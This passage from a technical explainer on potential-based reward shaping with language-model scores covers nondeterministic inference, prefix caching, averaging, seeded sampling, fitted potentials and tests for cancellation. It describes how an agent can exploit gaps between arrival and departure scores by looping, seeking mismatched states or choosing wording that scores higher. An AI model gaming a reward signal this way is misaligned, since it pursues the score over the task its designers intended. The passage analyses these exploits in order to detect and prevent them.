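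When the software recomputes both scores, every route from the start totals −0.3. As Bahrpeyma explains, this is ordinary shaping with the current potential, so the best policies don't change. However, each change to the potential changes the target for the value estimate. The state with the key in hand is worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 under the old potential and 0.39 under the new one.

Keeping the original terms preserves the rewards the agent received, but a training batch can then mix terms computed from old and new scores. Suppose the start's score falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the agent stopped dropping the key before the change. Its stored key-dropping moves keep the shaping term 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.203. From newer moves, the agent has learned that the start is worth 0.9801 − 0.2 = 0.7801. It therefore values dropping the key at −0.203 + 0.99 × 0.7801 = 0.569, compared with 0.49 for opening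 the door, and goes back to dropping the key until new moves correct the estimate.

Bahrpeyma concludes that no way of handling stored moves gives exact cancellation, an accurate record of past rewards and a steady target at once. One compromise is to change the potential only between rounds of training and then discard or down-weight the old moves. Another is to limit how fast the potential can change. He found no controlled study that compares the options.

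Bahrpeyma also questions Müller and Kudenko's system, which retrains its potential every 4,000 steps and recomputes the shaping rewards in a buffer of 200,000 moves. Without recomputation, the buffer could mix about 50 versions of the potential. He argues that the paper is unclear about whether one or both scores change. Both probably do, because the published algorithm recomputes the whole shaping reward with the updated network. If so, each version of the potential preserves the best policies, though this follows from the theorem for fixed potentials, not the one for changing potentials that the paper cites. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the frequent changes may hinder convergence.

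A permanent table of language-model scores avoids the problem as long as nobody changes its entries.

### Why temperature zero can give two scores

If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the software wouldn't need to store scores. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee this, because the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) can depend on how busy the server is.

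Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model sums long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, servers process requests from different users together in batches. Programs on the graphics chip, called kernels, split the sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can change how a model's results are rounded. The change is usually tiny, but it can determine which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

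In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified varying batch size as the main reason nearly all model servers give inconsistent answers. Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

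This problem is less likely to affect a short score than a long answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. A score is therefore less likely to change if it comes at the start of the answer than if it follows a page of reasoning. When a score does change, it can jump by a whole step, such as from 0.5 to 0.6.

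#### Differences that may not average out

Prefix caching is another cause, besides batching. Servers save the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. Scoring prompts are well suited to this because they all share the same instructions.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how prefix caching affected output at temperature zero on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. Requests were processed one at a time to rule out batching effects. Without prefix caching, repeated runs matched down to the probability of every token. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to 4 bits. A single short score would change much less often, because each task involved about ten requests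 and a long transcript.

The pattern of the differences matters more for shaping. When the researchers restored the same saved calculations before each run, the cached answers matched one another exactly but still differed from the uncached ones. If the arrival call computes a prompt from scratch and the departure call reuses the saved calculations, a state on the borderline between two scores could get 0.6 on arrival and 0.5 on departure every time. Unlike scoring noise, this gap would not average out, and the agent could learn to seek that state.

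### What deterministic serving costs

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the two sources of variation. A fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator, controls the random choice of tokens, and batch-invariant serving controls the rounding. Scores sampled above temperature zero are repeatable only with both.

Serving software now offers deterministic decoding, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured larger slowdowns on bigger models.

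| Source | Test | Effect of batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 26 seconds became 55, or 42 with an improved kernel |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on typical training workloads | Average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster setups |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed determinism | Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second |
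| Zhao and colleagues | Large models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 | Output fell by up to 74% |

Researchers have found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size during generation so that the standard kernels always split the sums the same way. This produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks and redo any part that doesn't match. They check only the requests that need determinism.

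By late 2026, two major serving programs let users turn on determinism with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta, but lists tested models from many families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that accepts a separate seed for each request, and includes a test that compares answers with and without prefix caching.

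Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the way the model is split across chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that give identical results regardless of how many chips share the model, but the other changes can still alter a score. Someone who recomputes scores instead of storing them has to keep all of these conditions fixed, and users of a company's hosted model usually can't choose its kernels.

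For shaping, storing the arrival score is more reliable than any of these methods and has less overhead, since it takes one variable and works with any model. Deterministic serving is still useful for reproducing a training run exactly.

### The same state in different words

Deterministic decoding gives the same prompt the same score every time, but shaping needs the same score for the same state, however the prompt describes it. In the earlier example, two captions of the key state averaged 0.53 and 0.47. A deterministic model could return exactly those scores every time, but if the software used the first caption on arrival and the second on departure, the agent would still gain 0.06 per visit, about six times the threshold for endless loops.

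Removing the noise makes such a gap easier to find. With σ = 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.06 takes about 44 scores of each wording, by the sample-size formula used earlier, but with a deterministic model one of each is enough. An agent that writes part of the scored text could therefore learn much sooner which wording scores higher.

Keying the table on the simulator's variables removes the gap, because both captions then lead to the same entry. That entry holds the score of whichever caption the model scored first. If the state includes the agent's own text, a key built from those variables can't replace the text, and the software should carry the arrival score forward.

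## Averaging, shared randomness and fitting one potential function

Storing a score makes the shaping terms cancel, but it also preserves whatever error the score contained. Averaging several calls reduces the error itself. If the software calls the model n times for each score and the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

σ²/n

With σ = 0.1, five calls cut the standard deviation to 0.045. If the errors of any two calls have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

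σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that the calls have in common, and averaging more calls reduces only the rest. With ρ = 0.3, averaging five calls leaves 44% of the variance, compared with 20% if the calls were independent, and more calls can't bring it below 30%.

An average still varies from one batch of calls to the next, so a state's arrival and departure scores still differ. In the locked room, the leftover has a standard deviation of 0.20 with fresh scores. Reducing this to 0.0195, the return lost to the detour, would take about 100 independent calls per score, or about 2,600 on an endless run.

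### Which errors average out

The common part of the error prevents cancellation only if it changes between arrival and departure. Suppose the software makes five calls with one caption when the agent enters a state and five with another caption when the agent leaves. Averaging each batch doesn't remove the effect of its caption's phrasing, so the difference between the two effects remains. But if the model's score for the state is wrong by the same amount under either caption, that error cancels.

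| What the software averages | Errors that shrink | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls with one prompt | Scoring noise | Phrasing effects and the model's misjudgements |
| One call for each of several paraphrases | Scoring noise and phrasing effects | The model's misjudgements |
| One call to each of several models | Scoring noise and misjudgements peculiar to one model | Misjudgements and phrasing effects common to the models |

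Sunkavalli (2026) measured several of these errors together in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for about 60% of the variance in scores. Differences in the models' overall strictness accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for 14.3%. Variation between repeated calls to the same model accounted for only 7.8%, equivalent to a σ of 0.043 on a scale of 0 to 1.

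Sunkavalli concludes that repeating calls "sharpens a biased estimate", which is a problem for essay grading but matters less for shaping, because one model's bias cancels and the 7.8% is the part that doesn't. Switching models between calls would be a mistake, though. If the software picked one of the twelve models at random for each call, their disagreements would become scoring noise, and σ would rise from 0.043 to 0.098.

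*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, found a similar pattern. The standard deviation over ten runs of one judge averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure, compared with 0.100 to 0.221 across three judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results at the default settings. A panel of models is therefore safe for shaping only if the same models score a state on both arrival and departure.

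Phrasing effects are harder to estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise, and that three paraphrases are too few to measure the variation from phrasing. If phrasing effects are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation based on three paraphrases runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With ten paraphrases, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

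Measurements on one model may not apply to another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while differences in how strategies affected each judge explained another 5.6%. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that replacing a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction cut Qwen3-32B's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With another judge, the effect differed in size, and on hard questions it reversed. Changing Qwen3-32B's temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The paper treats this as an upper limit on run-to-run variation but, as discussed earlier, a stable average is weak evidence that individual scores are stable.

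#### Panels of models

Adding models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Rearranging the formula for correlated averages gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

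n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's panel of nine models is worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the errors they shared.

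These errors depend mostly on the item being judged, so a fixed panel would make the same errors when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. They limit how good the guidance can get, but they don't add to the part of the shaping terms that fails to cancel.

### Reading the average from the model's probabilities

As mentioned earlier, software that can read the probability a model assigns to each possible score can calculate the average without sampling:

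score = sum of (probability × value) / sum of probabilities

where both sums run over the valid scores. Suppose the model gives a state a 20% probability of a 4, 60% of a 5 and 20% of a 6, on a scale of 1 to 10. Sampled scores would have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, or 0.07 after rescaling. The weighted average is 5.0 every time, which is what unlimited calls with that prompt would average.

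The division matters because the model may put some probability on words that aren't scores. If 10% went to words such as "The", the undivided sum would be 4.5 instead of 5.0. If that share were different on departure, there would be a repeatable gap between the two sums. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-70B, TrustJudge's scores conflicted with direct comparisons in 14.9% of cases, compared with 15.8% for an earlier weighted method without the division.

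The answer format also matters. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a score such as 3.8 usually takes several tokens, so the first token's probabilities are a poor guide to the full score. Hounwanou and colleagues prompt for a number between 0 and 1, so the first token is "0" for nearly every state. A single-token scale avoids this problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

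Weighted scores are also limited by access to token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens, so some scores on a 100-point scale may be missing. *RubricRefine* (2026) couldn't use weighted scores with OpenAI's o3-mini because that model provides no token probabilities.

#### When the model reasons first

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested weighted scores on a 20-level scale, using letters so that each level took one token. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two attempts at speeding up a database query. The correct attempt included a check of its result against the original database, and the failed one didn't. The model made the comparison 100 times, each time writing an analysis before scoring.

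| Score used | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Weighting removed the ties but not the variation between runs, because the probabilities depend on the analysis that comes before them. Tied scores have an advantage for shaping, because the terms for a state that gets a 5 on nearly every call cancel on nearly every visit. However, they give the agent no guidance for choosing between two such states. The weighted average gives some guidance but leaves a small mismatch on almost every visit.

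On a larger set of attempts at computer tasks, one weighted score picked the correct attempt 74.7% of the time, and an average of 16 weighted scores picked it 77.5% of the time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the tapering gains from averaging to correlated errors on the harder examples. One weighted score did about as well as an average of 16 ordinary ones, so weighting takes much less compute to reach the same accuracy.

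Weighted scores also cope better with the rounding differences described earlier, because a tiny change in the probabilities barely moves their average.

Kwok and colleagues then used their scores in reinforcement learning. On a simulated robot task, the agent reached a given success rate about 1.8 times as fast as with the task reward alone. But they added the score itself at every step instead of the change in score, so the terms don't cancel. With a weight of 0.1, an agent that stayed beside an open door, a state scored at 0.8, would collect 0.08 per step, or about 8 in total, compared with 1 for finishing.

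### Giving two calls the same random numbers

When the software samples a score, a random number determines which score it gets. The software can use the same seed and prompt for both calls in a step, so the two errors tend to have the same sign. For example, suppose each state has a 25% chance of a score 0.1 below its mean, a 50% chance of the mean and a 25% chance of a score 0.1 above it. If the sampler arranges scores from low to high and draws the random number 0.9, both states get their high score, and the two errors almost cancel in γY − X.

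Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. If ρ is the correlation between the two states' errors, the noise in one shaping term has variance

σ²(1 + γ² − 2γρ)

This variance is 1.98σ² with independent errors and 0.40σ² with ρ = 0.8, a fivefold reduction with no extra calls. The value 0.8 is only illustrative. Real samplers may not arrange the scores in order, and if the model writes out its reasoning, the two answers soon diverge and the shared seed may do little to correlate their errors.

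A leftover remains because a state's arrival score uses one step's seed and its departure score uses the next step's. The difference between the two scores still has a standard deviation of 0.14. But when a seed makes the score subtracted for leaving one state too high, the score added for entering the next tends to be too high as well, so the errors partly cancel. On an endless run, the leftover's standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.45, about the same as with five independent calls per score.

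The software must draw new seeds in each episode. Suppose the first move always uses seed 1 and the second always uses seed 2, and holding the key scores 0.6 under seed 1 and 0.5 under seed 2. In every episode, an agent that picks up the key on its first move then gains 0.1 before discounting. In a larger task, the agent could learn to time its moves to gain from such differences.

#### One seed for the whole episode

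If the software uses one seed for every call in an episode and inference is deterministic, the same prompt always gets the same score. This amounts to drawing one potential function Φ at random before the episode starts. The shaping terms then telescope, and if the final score is zero, their total is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does.

Changing the seed each episode gives a new function, so errors average out over training, unlike those in a permanent table. The method also requires no stored scores, which helps when several machines score moves from the same episode. But unlike carrying the arrival score forward, it requires the deterministic serving described earlier and identical prompts for the same state.

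Simulation researchers have long fixed random numbers in advance. Ng and Jordan (2000) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *PEGASUS*, to compare policies in a simulator with random events. They drew several starting states, each with its own list of random numbers, and tested every policy on the same states and lists, so that lucky draws could not favour one policy over another.

They used 30 such lists to train controllers in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle simulator, with an extra reward for progress. The goal was one kilometre away, and the longest of 500 test rides covered about 1.07 kilometres. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported rides of about 7 kilometres.

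Copying PEGASUS directly would not restore telescoping. Its simulator uses the next number on the list at each move, so a language model's arrival and departure calls would get different numbers. For shaping, the generator has to restart from the same seed on every call. Ng and Jordan also proved that, with infinitely many actions and a sufficiently complicated simulator, some policy can appear to earn 1 on every list in a fixed, reused set even though its true average is 0. An agent could exploit reused step seeds in much the same way.

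### Fitting a network to repeated rankings

The software can train a small network on many noisy judgements and use its output as the potential, instead of averaging calls for each state separately. As long as the network stays fixed during an episode, it gives a state the same number on arrival and departure. It can also pool evidence from similar states.

In an early example, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models rank pairs of consecutive states by how close they were to completing the task. They then fitted scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

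probability of ranking b above a = 1/(1 + e^−(Φ(b) − Φ(a)))

If a model ranks b above a in nine calls out of ten, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 2.2. For six out of ten it is 0.41, and for five out of ten it is 0. Lin and colleagues prove that when the model's ranking splits evenly, the two scores converge and the agent gets no reward for the move, and they build their method on this result. If all ten calls give the same ranking, fitting keeps pushing the scores apart, so the potential needs a bound.

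The experiments tested four language models on grid puzzles with zero, one or two locked doors. In the one-door puzzle, fitting raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 65% to 74% for Mixtral and from 89% to 97% for Llama-3-70B. The share barely changed for Llama-3-8B, which went from 54% to 55%, or for GPT-4, which was already at 98%. When Mixtral or Llama-3-8B ranked each pair only once, no agent learned the puzzles with locked doors.

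More rankings per pair helped. With five from Mixtral, agents learned faster and got higher returns in all four tasks tested. In the two-door puzzle, Lin and colleagues also replaced the language model's rankings with correct ones plus random errors. At 60% accuracy, agents got a return of about 0 with one ranking per pair and a nearly optimal return with ten. But these errors were independent across rankings, which is the easiest kind to average away. If a language model makes the same mistake in all ten calls, the fit treats the mistake as certain.

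#### The missing guarantee

Müller and Kudenko object that Lin and colleagues' method can learn suboptimal policies, because it departs from potential-based shaping. The reward for a move is

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

with no γ, although the agent discounts its rewards. Discounted over a path, each intermediate state therefore contributes an extra γ^(t−1)(1 − γ)Φ(s_t), so the intermediate scores don't cancel. The final score also stays in the total.

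More fundamentally, this difference replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. Restoring γ and setting the final score to zero would give every policy the same return, so the agent would have nothing to learn. The agent can learn where the goal is only from the final score, so the method depends on that score being right.

Suppose the fitted network scores the four states of the locked room at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, slightly underrating the goal. The three moves then earn 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, so an agent that stops at the open door gets 0.597, while one that finishes gets 0.499. In most of their tasks, Lin and colleagues add a penalty for each step, which they call essential for preventing such exploits. A large enough penalty would fix this example, but its size is another setting to choose. Using the fitted scores as a true potential on top of a task reward would avoid the problem.

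### Small models with unreliable answers

Müller and Kudenko do this with a network fitted to comparisons of images, and they limit its output to between 0 and 0.9. They get the comparisons from small vision-language models, which read both images and text. They use Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for a simulated robot arm and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for a simulated kitchen.

To measure accuracy, they took 100 images of each task from successful runs and had the model compare every image with itself and, in both orders, with every other image. That made 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

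| Task | Model | Correct answers | Chose the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |

The accuracy figures exclude answers of "no preference". They are also less precise than 10,000 comparisons would suggest, since the images for each task came from only two to four runs.

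Ovis2's bias towards the second image is a phrasing effect, so more calls with the images in the same order would not remove it. Müller and Kudenko sample the images at random, so each image of a pair is equally likely to come second, and the biased answers push both scores towards the same value. If the software always put the later image second, the network would instead learn to score later images higher.

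The order bias therefore weakens the guidance without affecting the cancellation. For a single pair of states centred on the middle of the range, the fitted potentials differ by about 0.09 if the model ranks the pair correctly 59.4% of the time, and by about 0.24 if it does so 75.3% of the time.

#### What the agents learned

Müller and Kudenko trained agents five times per task and method. Agents with the fitted potential learned faster than unshaped agents in all seven tasks, although the improvement was slight for the drawer and the door, where the labels were no better than chance. In the button task, agents with the fitted potential even outperformed those trained with a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the robot and the object.

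For comparison, the researchers also added the network's score directly to the task reward. This worked about as well as shaping for the window and the microwave, but interfered with learning for the button, the burner and the light switch. Both methods used the same kind of labels, so this is some of the best evidence that the potential form matters in practice.

In the test with deliberately wrong labels, described earlier, learning improved clearly once at least 60% of the labels were right. Agents with entirely wrong labels succeeded too, which makes the main results harder to interpret, because some of the improvement in the other tasks may also come from extra exploration. Training agents with a random but fixed potential would have shown how much of the improvement came from exploration.

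The flipped labels also differ from the model's own errors because each flip was independent. At 50% accuracy, the fitted scores should therefore move toward the same value, as in Lin and colleagues' proof. But a vision-language model can misread the same handle every time and produce a clear slope in the wrong direction.

Five new comparisons per round gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar ones. Müller and Kudenko chose 20. With a round every 4,000 steps, this is one model call per 200 steps, whereas carrying the arrival score forward takes about one call per step.

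#### Better comparisons, but no cancellation

Larger and newer models can be much more accurate, at least on text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on simulated household tasks and science experiments. Without training for the task, the models chose the state with more progress 92.5% of the time on average. The researchers construct a potential by listing milestones for each task and giving each state the value of the most advanced milestone it has matched. The models identified the right milestone 74.7% of the time.

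In all six comparisons, agents trained on changes in this potential succeeded more often than agents trained with GRPO on success alone, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from giving these agents a separate advantage for each step, since the GRPO agents received only one for a whole attempt.

Zhao and colleagues also give up the cancellation on purpose. They multiply each later reward by a factor below 1, on top of γ, so that the return depends on when the agent makes progress. With a factor of 0.5, going straight to the goal in the locked room would earn 0.24 from shaping instead of −0.2. They acknowledge that their method loses the policy-invariance guarantee.

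### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies for an episode of T moves with a final score of zero. The last column gives the standard deviation of the leftover on an endless run with σ = 0.1.

| Remedy | Model calls per episode | Exact cancellation? | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh score per call | 2T − 1 | No | 0.99 |
| Average of 5 calls, independent errors | 10T − 5 | No | 0.44 |
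| Average of 5 calls, ρ = 0.3 within each batch | 10T − 5 | No | 0.66 |
| New seed for each step, ρ = 0.8 | 2T − 1 | No | 0.45 |
| Probability-weighted score, no written reasoning | 2T − 1 | With deterministic inference and matching prompts | 0, or close to it |
| One seed per episode | 2T − 1 | With deterministic inference and matching prompts | 0 |
| Arrival score carried forward | T | Yes | 0 |
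| Fitted network | None, after labelling | If the network stays fixed during the episode | 0 |

Averaging takes many calls to reduce the leftover, but it is still useful once the software stores the result. For two neighbouring states with mean potentials 0.05 apart, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is 36% with one stored call per state, 21% with the average of five independent calls, and 4% with the average of 25. Making five calls per arrival takes 5T calls per episode, about half as many as making five on both arrival and departure.

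## Testing whether the shaping terms cancel

With a remedy that makes the shaping terms cancel exactly on paper, the software can still fail to cancel them, often without an error message. A cache key might include a timer, or the departure prompt might use a newer subgoal than the arrival prompt. The agent still trains, and its reward may even rise faster. Four checks can find such mistakes: rescoring the same states, comparing the arrival and departure code, summing the shaping terms over an episode, and running the agent around a loop.

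### Scoring the same states again

A retest estimates σ:

1. Save a sample of states from real episodes, with the exact prompts.
2. Turn off the cache and score each prompt several times, under the same settings and server load as in training.
3. Calculate the variance of each state's scores, average the variances and take the square root.

With 50 states and five scores each, the standard error of the estimate is about 5% of σ, if the errors are normal and equally large in every state.

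A small sample can miss noise that is concentrated in a few states. If 8 in 300 states are noisy, as Tiwari found for LLaMA-3-8B's scores, a sample of 50 has a 26% chance of missing them all. A sample needs about 111 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The largest variances are therefore worth examining as well as the average.

A retest also can't detect a gap between two prompts, because it repeats the same prompt.

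### Comparing arrival with departure

One can find such a gap by scoring each saved state with both the code that produces arrival scores and the code that produces departure scores. The average difference between the two scores estimates the gap, δ. The test has to include everything that happens between the two scoring calls in training, such as subgoal changes and any reasoning the agent writes before it moves.

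With independent errors, each difference has a variance of 2σ². For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of pairs of scores needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/δ²

The table gives this number for a gap of 0.02 and for 0.0101, the threshold above which an agent does better by never finishing.

| σ | Pairs to detect δ = 0.02 | Pairs to detect δ = 0.0101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 1,537 |
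| 0.067 | 176 | 690 |
| 0.035 | 48 | 188 |

A non-significant result doesn't show that the gap is harmless. After 392 pairs with σ = 0.1, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.014 either side of the estimate, so even if the measured average difference is zero, the true gap could exceed the threshold. Ruling that out would take at least 753 pairs.

Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. Suppose holding the key scores 0.1 higher on arrival than on departure, and the open door scores 0.1 lower. The average gap is zero, but an agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up gains 0.1 each time. The problem is visible in the variance of the differences, which is 0.03 instead of the 0.02 that scoring noise alone would produce.

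### Adding up an episode

The episode account tests the rewards that the agent actually received. The software logs every score and shaping reward, discounts the shaping rewards to the start and adds them up. It then calculates

remainder = total shaping − (γ^T Y_T − X_0)

With stored scores, the remainder must be zero apart from rounding error, so a single episode can expose a fault without any statistics. In the earlier locked-room example with fresh scores, the shaping total was 0.0921 and the start scored 0.20. The remainder is their sum, 0.2921, which is the amount that did not cancel.

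The account can also reveal small coding mistakes. Suppose the software omits the γ in the shaping term. With scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, the shaping terms for the three moves in the locked room are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8. Their discounted total is −0.1871, so the remainder is 0.0129. This is clearly not zero, though it would be easy to overlook on a graph of returns.

The shaping rewards should come from the data the agent trains on, because recalculating them from the scores would hide any clipping or skipped terms. Bahrpeyma suggests storing both potentials with each move in a replay buffer, which makes this possible for old moves too. He also warns that returns calculated over several moves can mix different versions of the potential. The account can check these returns as well, since the discounted shaping over any n consecutive moves should total γ^n times the last arrival score, minus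 the first departure score.

The test can miss two faults because its formula subtracts the scores at both ends. First, the agent may be keeping its final score, so the software should separately check that Y_T is zero whenever the task ends. Second, the remainder is zero even if the potential depends on the action, as in the method that Behboudian and colleagues corrected. The software should therefore fix each departure score before the agent chooses an action.

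With fresh scores, the remainder varies from episode to episode, and only its average should be zero. In the locked room, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 196 direct episodes, which contain 392 pairs of scores, the same number as before.

### Going round a loop

A loop test drives the agent along a scripted route of L moves that ends where it began. With one score per state, the discounted shaping total must be

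γ^L Φ(s_0) − Φ(s_0) = −(1 − γ^L)Φ(s_0)

If the agent starts with the key, drops it and picks it up again, the discounted sum of the shaping terms should be −0.0199 × 0.5 = −0.00995. The two terms are −0.302 and 0.295, and −0.302 + 0.99 × 0.295 = −0.00995, as expected. If neither the shaping terms nor their sum is discounted, the total must be zero.

With one score per visit, the start can get a new score when the agent returns, so the undiscounted total is Y_L − X_0 instead of zero. With fresh scores, each lap contains L arrival scores and L departure scores, so the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of σ√(2L), and a gap of δ adds Lδ to it. For a ten-step loop with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.447 and the gap adds 0.2. Detecting the gap takes about 40 laps. A test on a single lap would detect it only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

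Forty laps contain 400 pairs of scores, so a loop test needs about as many model calls as comparing the two pieces of code. Unlike that comparison, it tests the whole system as it runs, including the cache and any text the agent carries from one state to the next.

A negative total is also a fault. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several attempts, gives a reward of 0.1 times the difference between a program's test pass rate and the best earlier rate. If the pass rate goes from 0.5 to 0 and back to 0.5, the drop earns −0.05 and the recovery earns 0, so this part of the reward is not a potential difference. It discourages a model from temporarily breaking a program, even when doing so would lead to a better one.

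### Why loops matter

A hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever path they took. Similarly, a conservative force does zero net work around any closed path, and it can be written as the gradient of a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends this idea to discounted rewards by defining the gradient of Φ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term.

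They call a reward conservative if all endless routes from the same state have the same discounted total. Shaping with a bounded potential always has this property, and they prove that every conservative reward comes from such a potential. Routes that stop can be compared fairly only if they have the same start, end and number of moves, because discounting depends on the number of moves.

Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the 1999 result that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every environment. The original proof assumed the designer knew nothing about which moves were possible. They show that the result still holds when the designer knows some moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid, provided the agent could control which of the remaining next states it reaches. A reward that isn't conservative therefore changes the best policies in at least one task that fits the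 designer's knowledge.

#### When the agent can't go back

Some environments have no loops, for example because an opened door can't be closed. Jenner and colleagues' test for these environments uses diamonds, which are pairs of two-move routes with the same start and end. For example, an agent might pick up a key and then a map, or the map and then the key. The shaping terms must add up to the same total along both routes. If they do for every diamond, and any two moves from the same state can be completed to form a diamond, the reward is conservative.

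However, a diamond can miss a gap that is the same in every state. Each route passes through one middle state, so a gap of 0.02 adds the same amount to both. A test can detect such a gap by treating the end of the episode as a state where the agent stays forever without reward, as Jenner and colleagues do. An agent at the open door can then go to the goal and stay there, or wait once before going to the goal. Both routes take two moves, but waiting earns an extra 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198.

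A uniform gap is hard to see because, in a task that never ends, a constant reward per move is a form of potential-based shaping. A gap of 0.02 is equivalent to lowering every potential by 1.98, which doesn't affect the best policy. In a task that ends, the same gap acts like a final score of −2, so it penalises finishing.

If the state includes a growing transcript, two routes to the same place produce different states, so there are no loops or diamonds to test. The other three checks still work because they use saved prompts and logs. They also suit a live website that the software can't reset.

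#### Long loops

The shaping terms can cancel round every short loop but not round a long one, such as a corridor that runs round a block of wall. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method that separates short-loop from long-loop inconsistencies in rankings. They fit one score per item to a set of pairwise differences by least squares. If much of the data remains unexplained, no single set of scores describes it well. They then split the unexplained part into inconsistencies among groups of three items and inconsistencies that appear only round longer loops.

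The same kind of fit could be applied to average shaping rewards, with γ included in the differences. The averages need to cover many calls, or scoring noise will look like inconsistency.

### Choosing which loops to test

Random loops estimate the average gap, but an agent looks for the loop that gives it the most reward. Suppose that 5 of 500 states have a gap of 0.1 and the rest have none. The average gap over random visits is then 0.001, and detecting it would take about 157,000 pairs of scores. If two of the five states are neighbours, an agent could collect 9.9 in total by moving back and forth between them. Testing that loop would take about 16 pairs.

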